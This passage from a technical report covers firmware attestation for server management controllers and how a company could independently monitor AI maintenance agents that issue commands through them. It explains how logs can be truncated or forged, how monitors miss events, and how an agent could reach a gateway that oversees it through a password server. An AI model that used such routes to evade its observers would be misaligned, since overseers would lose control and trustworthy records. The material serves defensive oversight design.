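The verifier receives 60 instead of the expected 79, which shows that something has changed even though two of the three pieces are the same. To find out which piece changed, the verifier also needs the list of individual measurements. It repeats the calculation from the list and compares the result with the signed value. The list 12, 71, 30 gives 60, which matches the signed value and identifies the operating system as the changed piece. If the altered operating system sends the list 12, 45, 30 instead, the calculation gives 79, which does not match the signed 60 and shows that the list is false.

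Order matters because whatever runs first can control what runs after it. If the controller started the operating system before the boot loader, the register would go from 45 to 50 to 83, and the verifier would detect the change. A register that just added the measurements together would contain 87 whichever ran first.

The toy function is too weak for real use. In the changed machine, management software with a measurement of 49 would bring the register back to 79, and an intruder could find one by trying about a hundred variants. A modern hash function such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, so searching for a match is infeasible.

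### Why an old report fails

Suppose the controller passes the check on Monday. The verifier sends the nonce 4417, and the protected component signs a report that contains 4417 and the register value 79. On Tuesday, after the intruder has changed the operating system and restarted the controller, the verifier sends the nonce 9062.

If the controller returns Monday's report, the nonce is wrong. If it changes 4417 to 9062 in that report, the signature no longer matches the contents. If it asks the protected component for a new signature, the new report contains the current register value, 60. Real nonces are much longer, so an intruder can't collect a signed report for every possible nonce in advance.

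Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces. In the first, the attester adds a signed time to its report, which requires a clock that an intruder cannot change. In the second, a central service regularly sends many machines a new shared identifier to include in their reports, so the verifier does not have to track a separate nonce for each machine. The second method could suit a large data centre, though a report remains acceptable until its identifier expires.

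A nonce proves when the component signed the report, not when it took the measurements. A controller that started in March can sign a report in September that still contains the measurements from March.

### Protection, detection and recovery

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018), written for makers and buyers, sets out three aims for firmware security. Protection means preventing unauthorised changes, detection means discovering those that happen anyway, and recovery means returning the machine to a good state quickly and securely.

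Signed firmware is mainly a form of protection. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, an open-source project's guide to the standard, gives the authentication of updates as an example. Measurement is used for detection, and AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* explains that the guidelines require a machine to detect changes to firmware and critical data before executing them. The components it lists as covered include management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and graphics processors as well as the boot firmware, so a server that checks only its boot firmware falls well short of the guidelines.

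Signatures and attestation help least with recovery. Compromised firmware can block an update, as iLOBleed did, so reliable recovery needs a clean copy that the running firmware cannot alter and a separate component that can load it. RFC 9334 gives a related example for machines that malicious software prevents from restarting. In it, a timer in a protected component forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh evidence that the machine is healthy.

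A company could use such a timer on its controllers, but it would have to plan for the verifier's failures too. If the verifier went offline for an hour and every timer ran out, thousands of controllers might restart at once.

### SPDM and Caliptra

A server has many components with their own firmware, and the verifier usually cannot contact each of them directly. DMTF's Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard that lets one component request another's certificates, have it sign a random challenge to prove its identity, obtain signed measurements of its firmware and settings, and set up an encrypted connection with it. A management controller can use SPDM to check a network card or graphics processor from a different maker.

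RFC 9334 calls this arrangement a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the others and forwards it to the verifier. If the controller is the lead attester, an intruder who compromises it can withhold a network card's report but cannot forge it, because the card signs the report with its own key. The verifier therefore needs a list of the components in each server, or it may not detect that a report is missing.

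SPDM carries firmware measurements, but their reliability depends on the component that takes and signs them. Caliptra is an open-source design for such a component, which chip makers can build into processors, graphics processors and other chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022, and CHIPS Alliance hosts it. CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, requires the surrounding chip to report the code and configuration it starts with to Caliptra. Caliptra stores these measurements and signs them with keys that it derives from a secret unique to each chip.

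Putting the root inside the chip makes physical tampering harder. Someone with access to the circuit board can insert a device between a separate security chip and the firmware storage it checks, but doing this inside a processor is much harder. Caliptra also measures settings that affect security, such as whether someone has turned on debugging functions that expose a customer's data. A server running the right firmware could still be unsafe if such a function were on.

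Caliptra's core covers measurement and identity. Version 2.1 can add updates and recovery through a larger subsystem. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) puts this subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates, 62 per cent of them for cryptography and key handling. Version 2.1 also supports signatures that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

Anyone can inspect Caliptra's hardware design and firmware, which is unusual for chip security. Microsoft also hired outside specialists at NCC Group to examine version 0.9, and *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) reports their findings. This scrutiny makes an undiscovered fault less likely, but a chip maker can still connect a sound design badly to the rest of the chip. Caliptra's own threat model includes a surrounding chip that sends it false measurements, and lists no countermeasure beside that threat.

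### What AI servers have today

AI server makers have adopted many of these parts. NVIDIA's attestation documentation for Grace-Blackwell racks, which combine its CPUs and GPUs, defines SPDM, roots of trust both inside and outside the chips, and a standard format for reference values. The company's BlueField cards can also use SPDM to report signed measurements of their firmware and software, according to *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure*.

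At the Hot Chips conference in 2025, Microsoft showed a server design for its Azure cloud that includes Caliptra, along with a secure management controller and a separate root of trust for the whole machine. Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, wrote in 2022 that Azure used Cerberus, a security design from 2017, to enforce the integrity of controller firmware and keep malicious software from persisting there. He also introduced Hydra, a controller whose built-in root of trust can withhold a debugging connection until the controller has attested, which limits what a compromised controller can do to the host. Axiado, which makes the management chip with built-in AI, says its chip also contains Caliptra.

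Buyers' requirements are also becoming stricter. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a security baseline from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre hardware designs. The baseline requires a root of trust to measure firmware and report the results through SPDM 1.5 or later. It also requires rollback protection and names Caliptra as the preferred root of trust for the platform. However, a conference programme that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published in August still described a feature as anticipated for SPDM 1.5, which suggests that the version was unfinished at the time. The baseline is therefore probably a better guide to future servers than to those already in use.

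The same programme describes a gap that particularly affects management controllers. Makers ship controller firmware as one large signed image, and current attestation covers it only as a whole. A mismatch shows that the image differs, but not whether the difference is in the web interface, the network software or the part that installs updates. Speakers from Microsoft and KonaSense proposed measuring each software package separately and listing the approved packages in a public log, where makers can add entries but not change or remove them.

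Bryankel reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra but gives no number of chips or servers. A server that can attest does not protect its owner if nobody requests the reports, and even a reliable count of such servers would not show how many companies run a verifier, keep their reference values up to date and act when a server fails verification.

### Changes after start-up

Measured boot covers firmware only when it loads. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running firmware to change its code in memory, the register keeps its old value and the next report still matches. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change right after it produces its evidence, and that a verifier can only limit how old the evidence is. Eclypsium's altered model weights were a similar change, but in the host's memory.

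A restart clears changes that exist only in memory and produces new measurements. But a management controller normally keeps running when its host restarts, so an administrator who restarts a server every week may leave its controller running for a year. The company has to restart the controller separately, by a method that does not rely on the controller's firmware to carry out the restart. A restart does not repair the flaw that allowed the changes, so an intruder who still has access to the controller could exploit it again.

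Some security components can measure memory repeatedly while the machine runs. This shortens the time a change can go unnoticed, but it works better for program code, which should stay the same, than for data that changes constantly.

### Missing reference values

A verifier can only recognise firmware for which it has a reference measurement. If a network card maker releases an update without publishing the new measurement, the verifier can't tell an updated card from a compromised one. It can reject both and take healthy servers out of service, or accept both and let the compromised card through.

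Small gaps in a verifier's reference values add up because a server has many components. Suppose each server has 25 measured components, and the verifier has a 98 per cent chance of having the right reference value for each one. If the gaps are independent, the verifier has a complete set for only about 60 per cent of servers, and the other 40 per cent can set off false alarms.

A common format would help makers supply the values. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists one, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which was still a draft in early 2026. NVIDIA's documentation for Grace-Blackwell racks already refers to it.

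If a maker publishes no reference measurements, a company can measure the firmware on its own servers when they arrive and check for later changes. It can also compare machines of the same model. If 199 of 200 identical servers report one value and the other reports a different one, an engineer should examine that server. Neither method would detect firmware that someone had altered in the same way on every machine before delivery.

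Reference values also need removal dates. After HPE released its corrected boot firmware for the EDK II flaw, the measurement of the previous version still identified genuine HPE firmware. A verifier that kept this value on its approved list would pass servers with the flaw. A verifier with an up-to-date list could find every unpatched server, more reliably than an inventory of the version numbers that servers report without proof. The company should keep the verifier's reports confidential, because an attacker could also use them to find unpatched servers.

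### Faults in the root of trust

All of these checks depend on a root that no earlier component measures. The root's keys can be insecure even if its code is correct. Supermicro's *Security Center* page lists a July 2024 problem called PKFAIL, in which some products used insecure keys as the root of trust for their boot firmware. AMI had generated the keys and supplied them to Supermicro as an example.

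A longer series of faults affected the check that Supermicro's management controllers make before accepting new firmware. In January 2025, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* announced a fix for CVE-2024-10237, a flaw in the design of this check found by Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA. An attacker could use the flaw to install firmware that Supermicro had not approved.

The fix was incomplete. Researchers at the firmware security company Binarly found a bypass (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). Ivanov (2025) reports in Binarly's account that CVE-2025-6198 also lets an attacker bypass the controller's root of trust. Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, told SecurityWeek that the findings show "how fragile firmware validation can be, even with supposed hardware-backed security" (*Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack*).

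In September 2025, Supermicro credited Binarly, rated both flaws 7.2 out of 10 and published the firmware versions that fix them. Its advisory lists about 30 boards for CVE-2025-7937 and more than 90 boards and modules for CVE-2025-6198. Supermicro was still testing affected products and knew of no malicious use. CISA also found no exploitation of CVE-2025-7937 but rated its technical impact as "total", according to a record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

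The September fixes did not end the matter either. In January 2026, Supermicro announced two more flaws in the same area, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, again from Binarly. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, treats them as part of the same story and hopes that this third article will be the last. Supermicro again knew of no malicious use, but warned that some machines might need an intermediate firmware version before they could take the fix. The three advisories give these versions for three of the affected boards:

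| Board | Fix of January 2025 | Fix of September 2025 | Fix of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X11DGQ | 3.77.13 | 3.77.16 | 3.77.17 |
| X12STW-F | 01.05.29 | 01.07.03 | 01.08.08 |
| X13DEM | 01.03.38 | 01.05.01 | 01.06.10 |

An owner who promptly installed the first fix would still have been running firmware that was genuine, signed and apparently up to date, but vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Supermicro's *Security Center* also lists a root of trust and SP 800-193 among the specifications for its X12 and X13 servers, and notes that some features may not apply to every product. Such a list describes the design, so a buyer should ask who has tested how well it works.

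The severity rating is based on an attacker who already has high privileges on the controller. An intruder with an administrator's password has those privileges, and a maintenance agent that installs firmware might have them too. A company can reduce the risk by updating controllers from a separate account that the agent cannot use.

Attestation is still useful despite the Supermicro flaws. They affect the controller's decision to accept firmware, but a separate chip that measured the same firmware would still produce an unexpected hash. The risk is greater when one component checks the signature, takes the measurement and signs the report, because a single fault could defeat all three.

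### Known code and known conduct

Suppose the verifier checks a controller at 1:00 a.m. and receives the expected value. At 1:10, the maintenance agent confuses two server names and tells this controller to reinstall a working machine. At 1:20, the verifier checks the controller again and receives the same value. Both reports are correct because the controller was running the approved firmware each time. That firmware includes a function for restarting and reinstalling the host, and the agent used it through an approved interface with a valid account.

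RFC 9334 gives the example of a power grid or a chemical plant whose equipment accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation. This keeps out a device with altered software, but an unaltered device can still send a harmful command if its user has permission to do so. This would be true whether an AI agent sent the command deliberately or an intruder sent it using the agent's password.

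Attesting the agent's own machine helps only a little more. It could show that the machine loaded the approved agent program and, if the measurements extend that far, the approved model file. If the agent were a simple maintenance script, an engineer could then predict much of what the machine will do by reading the script. But a language model with the same weights can take different actions depending on the request, the logs it reads and the replies from its tools.

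Attestation can still help an investigator interpret other evidence. If the controller was running its maker's firmware at the time of the restart, a forged log entry is less likely, and the username in the entry deserves more weight. But entries may be missing because the log overflowed or an administrator cleared it, and attestation would not detect either event because neither changes the firmware's measurement. To find out what the agent told the controller to do, the company needs a record of those instructions.

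## Who can record the controller's actions from outside?

The controller receives every instruction, but whoever controls its firmware also controls its log. A company that wants a trustworthy record of what an agent told the controller to do therefore needs an independent observer that neither the agent nor the controller can change. Five kinds of equipment or procedure could do part of this job.

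| Observer | What it records | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for management requests | Each request, who sent it and the reply | Requests that reach the controller by another route | The team that runs the management systems |
| Passive recorder on the management network | Time, addresses and size of each connection | The contents of encrypted connections, and anything on the host's internal connection | The network team |
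| Programmable network card | Programs, files and connections in the host's memory | Instructions that reach the controller over the management network | Whoever installs the card's firmware |
| External power meter | Changes in the server's power use | Who caused a change, and why | The data centre's facilities staff |
| Offline inspection of firmware memory | The exact firmware stored on the chip | Past instructions, and changes that exist only in running memory | Technicians with physical access |

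### A gateway for management requests

A gateway is a server between the agents and the controllers. It checks each request against the company's rules, records it, and forwards it using a controller password that the agent never receives. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the controller, so the gateway can read the whole request. It can also refuse a request, such as one to clear a log.

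Some intermediaries can record much less. CERN, the European physics laboratory, restricts management interfaces to trusted devices and lets administrators send their browser traffic through a trusted proxy, according to its help page *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) access*. Such a proxy forwards an encrypted connection without decrypting it, so its logs could show who connected to a controller but not what commands they sent.

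A gateway's record is useful only if it stays complete when equipment fails. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested this with Oathpost, a system that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost writes each decision to a database before it answers, and returns an error if the write fails. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database, a broken network connection and a full disk, and compared 155,946 requests with the log. Every decision a client received was in the log exactly once. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. With that setting, crashes in five runs lost seven decisions that clients had already received.

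This is good evidence for the design, though it comes from one laptop and assumes an honest operator. It also shows that one customer's log could sustain only about 58 decisions a second, whereas a company that reads the sensors of 10,000 controllers once a minute sends about 167 requests a second. Such a company could use the slower, safer method only for requests that change something, or divide its servers among several logs.

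The company also has to decide what happens when the gateway cannot write its record. Blocking a maintenance agent for a few minutes usually does little harm, but an engineer may need to shut down an overheating server at once. Oathpost allows a different rule for each role, so some calls are blocked while others go ahead and leave a marker on the client's disk. Shaw notes that calls go ahead by default, so a company that wants its agent's calls blocked has to change the setting.

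A gateway can't record requests that bypass it. According to Industrial Cyber, NSA and CISA guidance recommends putting controllers on a separate virtual network and limiting which machines may communicate with them. If only the gateway may communicate with a controller, an agent that has found the controller's password still has no direct network route to it.

### Encryption and the host-side path

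A passive recorder receives a copy of the network traffic and sends nothing, so engineers can still manage their servers if it fails. It is also a good check on the gateway, because a connection to a controller from any address other than the gateway's means the restriction has failed.

Recording the traffic reveals little about the instructions themselves, because Redfish normally runs over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. NVIDIA's *Platform Management Interface* describes this setup for the controller on its BlueField cards. The two ends of a connection agree on a temporary key without sending it, so a third party who copies all the traffic still cannot read it. With current versions of the encryption, even someone with the controller's permanent private key could not decrypt an old recording.

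A request to restart a host and a request to change its boot settings may each take a few hundred bytes, and they look the same in the recording. An installation image of several gigabytes is easy to notice, but the recording doesn't show whether it is the approved one. The gateway could give the recorder its temporary keys, which would let the company check the gateway's log against the actual traffic. The recorder would then also hold controller passwords and need the same protection as the gateway.

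The recorder also has to be on the network that carries the controller's traffic. A controller that shares the host's network adapter may send its traffic over the ordinary network, and a recorder on the management network would not receive it.

Requests over the host's internal connection to its controller, such as the one NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes, bypass both the gateway and the recorder, so a company that relies on those two needs a separate check on this connection. The simplest is to turn the connection off on servers that do not need it and verify regularly that it stays off. On other servers, the host can log each program that opens the connection and immediately send the entries to another machine. The controller's log of logins over the connection provides a second record, which helps if an intruder has taken over only the host.

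Boot firmware can use the internal connection before the operating system starts logging. *Peacock* (2026) presents a system that records boot firmware's activity, protects the records with the Trusted Platform Module, and has an outside server verify them before anyone relies on them. It also evaluates the system against real malware that infects boot firmware. The system could help explain what happened during startup, but it doesn't monitor the management controller.

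### What a network card can observe

NVIDIA's DOCA Argus runs on a BlueField card and reads the memory of the attached host. According to the *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus identifies the host's Linux kernel and uses a matching memory map to find the kernel's information about programs, files and connections. It then applies rules to decide what to report. Argus doesn't need an extra monitoring program on the host that an intruder there could switch off.

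Argus can report new processes, commands typed in the Bash shell, loaded kernel modules and network connections. It raises an alert if it finds, for example, a hidden process or a program that was not in the original image of a container (a packaged application). None of its listed messages covers instructions to the management controller. If an agent restarted the host over the management network, Argus could report only the effects.

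Those effects are still useful evidence. Each message contains an identifier that changes each time the host's kernel starts, so a new one confirms a restart without relying on the controller's log. Argus might also show when a program on the host contacts the controller over an internal network link, because the program has to open a connection, which Argus should report. The guide does not mention this use.

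Argus scans memory repeatedly, with a delay between scans that an administrator can set. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues, 2017) explains that monitors that take periodic snapshots cannot detect an attacker who makes a change and reverses it before the next snapshot. Argus also supports only Linux hosts, and NVIDIA has tested it with only one family of hypervisors. It does not send its findings to an outside collector by default, so a company has to turn this on if it wants a copy that survives the loss of the card.

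Argus also requires the host's IOMMU, which can restrict devices' access to memory, to be in passthrough mode, where the host's own devices can reach memory largely without restriction. But memory-access protection was NVIDIA's answer to Eclypsium's demonstration of altering a running model. Installing Argus therefore adds a monitor but also gives the card memory access that it could misuse if compromised.

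NVIDIA says that the card also has its own management controller, that its infrastructure software installs the controller's firmware, and that settings available through the controller determine whether the host can reach the card's embedded processor. An agent that maintains every controller in the building might therefore have an account on this one, in which case Argus would not be independent of the agent, even though it would be independent of the host.

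NVIDIA has made strong claims for Argus without publishing the figures needed to assess them. Ozery says in *NVIDIA Brings Cybersecurity to Every AI Factory* that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing products that need no software on the host. The full announcement, which T0@st reposted on the hardware site TechPowerUp, also promises "eliminating false positives". It gives no detection or false-alarm rate and does not describe the test behind the speed figure. The service guide gives no rates either.

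### Power meters and firmware inspection

Every program uses electricity, so a meter outside the computer could in principle reveal software that hides from the operating system. *Towards Malware Detection via CPU Power Consumption* (Bridges, Hernández Jiménez and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a Dell desktop. The researchers measured the processor's power supply about 60 times a second while a script left the computer idle, opened browser windows and copied the Windows registry, a database of settings. They used ten clean runs as the baseline, then tested five more clean runs and three runs with each of five rootkits.

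Their detector gave each run one vote for every unusual feature in its power data and raised an alarm above 11.2 votes. The clean runs received 5 to 11 votes and the infected runs 16 to 20, so the detector identified all 15 infections without a false alarm. But there were only five clean runs, which is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a detector that wrongly flagged 45 per cent of clean runs would have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising no false alarms in five runs. Other detectors, which the researchers trained on both clean and infected runs, wrongly flagged 3 of 15 clean runs, and 17 to 18 per cent of their alarms were false.

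Bridges and colleagues concluded that their method did not suit ordinary, changing workloads and proposed running a fixed set of tasks as a periodic test. *Malware Detection on General-Purpose Computers Using Power Consumption Monitoring* (2017), for example, reports that one rootkit noticeably increased power use in every comparison made while the computer was idle, but in only a third of those made while the browser was opening.

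Neither study tested a management controller. The task would probably be harder, because a controller uses a few watts in a server that may use hundreds or thousands. A meter can show much more reliably whether the server lost power at 1:10 a.m. That is useful if the controller's log contains no shutdown, provided that the agent cannot administer the meter.

Technicians can inspect firmware offline by reading it directly from its chip. This can reveal altered firmware, but no copy of the firmware shows the instructions that the controller received. Inspection requires physical access and usually downtime, so a company might do it during scheduled maintenance. There appear to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for this method on working servers.

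### How a hash chain reveals a missing entry

Most of these observers keep logs, and an intruder may later try to alter them. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described how to detect changes to a log on a machine that an intruder might take over. Their design links the entries in a hash chain. In simplified form, the rule is:

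h(i) = H(h(i-1) || event i)

This is the attestation register's rule applied to events instead of measurements, so each hash depends on every earlier event. The same toy function, the remainder after division by 97, illustrates this. Suppose a gateway records five events while an agent reinstalls a server, and an intruder later removes the third.

| Event | Code | Original log | Log without event 3 |
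|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent logs in | 11 | 0011 gives 11 | 0011 gives 11 |
| 2. It connects the installation image | 24 | 1124 gives 57 | 1124 gives 57 |
| 3. It restarts the host | 35 | 5735 gives 12 | Removed |
| 4. It disconnects the image | 42 | 1242 gives 78 | 5742 gives 19 |
| 5. It logs out | 80 | 7880 gives 23 | 1980 gives 40 |

If the intruder only deletes event 3, the entry for event 4 still contains the hash 78, which doesn't match the 19 that a verifier calculates. A more careful intruder also recalculates the later hashes, which produces a consistent log that ends in 40. To detect this, the verifier needs something that the intruder cannot change, such as a copy of the original final hash, 23, on another machine. The mismatch between 40 and 23 reveals the deletion, but the verifier cannot use it to recover event 3.

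Deleting entries from the end is easier. If events 4 and 5 are removed, the remaining hashes, 11, 57 and 12, are all still correct. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. They found that Schneier and Kelsey's design does not detect it in entries that the machine has not yet sent elsewhere, unless the verifier knows how many entries there should be. An accident can have the same effect. When Shaw's altered database lost seven decisions, every remaining chain still passed verification.

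A counter on another machine solves part of the problem. Suppose the gateway sends the verifier the number and hash of each new entry. If the last number the verifier received is 5 and the log ends at 3, two entries are missing. The gateway can also report every minute that it is running. If those reports stop at 1:10, the verifier can flag the gap for investigation by 1:12. Entries that the gateway writes after its last report can still disappear unnoticed, but shorter intervals between reports reduce the number that can be lost this way.

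Ma and Tsudik object that most logs record events as they happen, and that writing entries at a fixed rate wastes capacity. On a controller, these entries would soon fill the short log, so they should go straight to another machine. Ma and Tsudik's solution combines the signatures of all entries into one, and an intruder cannot remove the latest entries' signatures from it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a newer system also designed to prevent truncation.

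Schneier and Kelsey protect older log entries with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine uses the key to calculate an authentication code for the entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old one. A trusted machine that knows the first key can calculate all the others. An intruder who takes over after event 3 finds only the key for event 4. The intruder cannot reverse the hash to recover the earlier keys, and so cannot forge new codes for events 1 to 3.

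The intruder can, however, write a false event 4 with a valid code. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after a takeover. In a 2006 mailing-list message, which Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey repeated that such logs work only if the machine writes truthful entries. A hash chain on a controller with iLOBleed would have preserved the false reports of successful updates just as it would have preserved true ones. Such a log also cannot recover an event that the machine never recorded.

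Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for machines without a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine. They write that a machine with such a connection can simply send out each log entry immediately. Most data centres have this kind of connection, so immediate copying should come first. The hash chain then protects entries during network failures and lets an auditor check the stored copies.

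### Matching the records

Software can continuously compare records from different observers, so the company does not have to wait for someone to notice an outage. For a restart, four records should agree: the approved task, the request at the gateway, the event in the controller's log and the restart of the host.

The first two are easy to link. In Shaw's test, each request carried a unique identifier, which let the checker match requests with log entries without comparing times. A company can likewise number each approved task and have the gateway reject any change request that lacks a valid number. Later records may not include that number, though. A sample controller event in NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* has a time, a message and a severity, but no task number. The company then has to match the controller's event and the host's restart to the task by server and time. Matching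 is simpler if the gateway sends each controller only one change at a time.

| Approved task | Gateway request | Controller event | Host restart | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, if the details also match |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Why the gateway accepted an unapproved request |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | A request by another route, such as the host-side path |
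| No | No | No | Yes | A crash, a power cut, someone at the machine, or a missing controller entry |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A lost or altered controller entry |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A failed restart or a false report from the controller |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | A request that the gateway recorded but the controller never carried out |

A mismatch calls for an investigation but does not prove wrongdoing. In Shaw's test, faults left 287 decisions in the log that never reached the client, and another 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. In a separate test, 65 calls had two records because the client gave up waiting and wrote its own marker while Oathpost was still working. The matching software has to allow for late and duplicate records. It also should not treat a record of permission as proof that the action took place.

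Incomplete logs can make this method unworkable. Suppose a company has 1,000 approved restarts a day, and each of the four records is missing 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 39 restarts a day would then show a mismatch only because a record was missing. If each record were missing only 0.1 per cent of the time, there would be about four a day, few enough for engineers to investigate.

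Agreement between records is also weak evidence if one party controls several of them. An agent that could edit both the task list and the gateway's log could make an unapproved restart look normal in both. The controller's event and the host's restart would also match, because the restart did happen.

### Should the monitor share a chip with the controller?

Some chip makers want to put the monitor inside the management chip itself. Axiado (2025) argues that its on-chip agents work independently of the host's processor and operating system, respond in real time and can deal with threats before the operating system starts. Unlike an external recorder, a monitor there could also inspect requests after the controller decrypts them, including those from the host's internal connection.

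A single fault could disable both the controller and its monitor. If they share memory, an intruder who takes over the controller might be able to change the monitor's code. If they share a firmware update, a flaw in the signature check could let the intruder replace both at once. Chevalier and colleagues argue that sharing a processor or memory gives an attacker many ways to reach the monitor. Their design uses a co-processor with separate memory, so an attacker can influence it only through the messages it receives.

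The researchers tested the design on System Management Mode, a hidden mode of the host's processor, and not on a management controller. They modified the firmware to report its steps to the co-processor, which checked them against the paths the code should follow. The co-processor detected all four attacks they reproduced, with no false alarms. The test ran entirely in simulation, and four attacks chosen by the researchers themselves cannot establish a general detection rate.

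The experiment weakens the argument from speed, since the separate monitor could detect an attack within a millisecond. But it supports another argument for on-chip monitoring, which is that a distant monitor often lacks the information to interpret what it records. Chevalier and colleagues had to change the firmware to supply that information.

A similar choice arises in proposals for checking how countries use AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes separate devices, such as network taps and power meters, as a way to avoid the security problems of monitors built into the chips. Companies could add such devices to existing hardware, which would also help owners of servers without on-chip monitors.

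How serious the objection is depends on what the controller and the monitor share in a given product. Two processors on one chip with separate memory, firmware and reset controls are better isolated than two programs on one processor. A buyer should ask the maker about each of these and find out whether the controller can turn the monitor off. Attestation could show that the monitor loaded the approved code, but not that it is still working an hour later.

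A company can use an on-chip monitor to respond quickly and still keep its evidence off the chip. If the monitor reset a host by mistake, the gateway would have no record of a matching request, so an engineer would know to examine the chip. The frequency of such mistaken resets is unknown because Axiado's announcement gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

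## What would independent oversight require?

A gateway, a power meter and an on-chip monitor each record part of what an agent does through a management controller. A company overseeing the agent also has to decide who administers these tools, which actions need approval and how to repair a server whose controller it no longer trusts. The seven requirements below are a synthesis of the evidence on controllers and agents, not a published standard.

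| Requirement | What it means | How a company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The company observes every path by which a request can reach a controller | Compare the list of observed controllers with purchase records, and look for other open interfaces |
| Separation | The agent cannot change its observers, its passwords or its permissions | Trace what each machine that the agent administers controls in turn |
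| Outside records | Records go at once to a machine that neither the agent nor the controller can change | Try to delete a test entry with the agent's account |
| Independent reference values | A separate verifier compares firmware with approved measurements | Find out who can edit the approved list |
| Matched changes | Every change corresponds to an approved task | Pick recent changes at random and look for their approvals |
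| Stopping and restoring | People can stop the agent and repair a server without relying on its controller | Rehearse both on a spare server |
| Testing | Harmless events with a known cause produce the expected records and alerts | Count the events that the observers miss |

### Hidden routes to an observer

Coverage depends on the least protected server. If a gateway handles the requests to 9,900 of a company's 10,000 controllers, an intruder can look for one of the other 100. A single controller may also accept requests in several ways, so a company that sends all its Redfish traffic through the gateway still has a gap if the same controllers accept IPMI messages from other machines.

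Separation is harder to check, because control over one machine can give control over another. Suppose the maintenance agent looks after server 12 and has no account on the gateway. Server 12 runs the company's password system, which holds the gateway's administrator password. The agent could take over the gateway, even though its list of permissions doesn't include the gateway.

A company can find such routes by drawing a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can change B. The agent is separate from an observer only if no series of arrows leads from the agent to the observer. Here the arrows run from the agent to server 12, to the password system and then to the gateway. Moving the password system to a server that the agent does not maintain would break the route. The company has to recheck the diagram whenever it moves a system, so it should probably automate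 the check.

The gateway's records are small enough to keep for years. At 1,000 changes a day and 1 kilobyte per change, a year's records take up about 365 megabytes. Some of the iLOBleed incidents happened at least a year before the public report on them, so an owner who deleted records after 90 days would have had little left to search.

### Approvals and emergency stops

An approval is easiest to match with later events if it names the server, the action, when it is valid and how many times the agent may act, such as permission to restart server 12 once between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m. Almost any action would match a broad approval to keep the servers healthy. For routine faults, the company can approve a type of action in advance and set a limit, such as five restarts an hour, after which a person has to decide.

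The limit matters because an agent can repeat a mistake quickly. The NSA warned that attackers could use controllers to spread disruptive instructions across a network, and an authorised agent could do the same after misreading a list of servers. An agent that restarted one server every two seconds would restart 300 in the ten minutes an engineer might take to respond, but only five with the limit. The gateway has to enforce the limit because a model could lose count of its own restarts.

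In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay about AI systems in companies generally, Microsoft chief executive Nadella (2026) argues that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. But cutting the connection while an agent is sending new firmware to a controller may leave the controller unable to start. The gateway therefore needs a normal stop, which refuses new requests but lets an installation finish, and an immediate stop for cases where the installation itself is dangerous.

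Shutting down the model does not undo requests that a controller has already accepted. If the controller is suspect, engineers need another way to cut the server's power, such as a remotely switched outlet. They also need a clean copy of the firmware that they can load without using the controller.

### Tests with harmless events

An engineer might restart a spare server without using the gateway and see whether the missing request raises an alert. The company could also install a genuine but outdated firmware version on an isolated machine and check that the verifier rejects it. The staff who respond to alerts should not know the test dates, or the company will learn only how they perform when they expect a test.

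A short run of successful tests does not rule out a substantial miss rate. If 30 tests raise 30 alerts, the observers could still be missing almost one event in ten, because a system with that miss rate would pass all 30 tests about 4 per cent of the time. It takes about 300 tests without a miss to bring the highest plausible miss rate down to one in 100, and the result applies only to the kinds of event that the company tested.

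### Would the requirements have helped in past cases?

Cloudborne, iLOBleed and the attacks on AMI's MegaRAC firmware offer a rough check of the list.

| Requirement | Cloudborne | iLOBleed | MegaRAC attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Might have recorded the change, if it included requests from the rented host | Too little known, because nobody established how the rootkit got in | A gateway as the only permitted route could have blocked attackers elsewhere on the network |
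| Separation | Could have prevented the change, if the provider had stopped customers from altering the controller | Too little known about the accounts involved | Little help from limited accounts, because the flaw bypasses the login |
| Outside records | Might have linked the change to a particular customer | Copies of the host's logs would have survived the disk wipes | Might have preserved the attackers' connections, but no such records are public |
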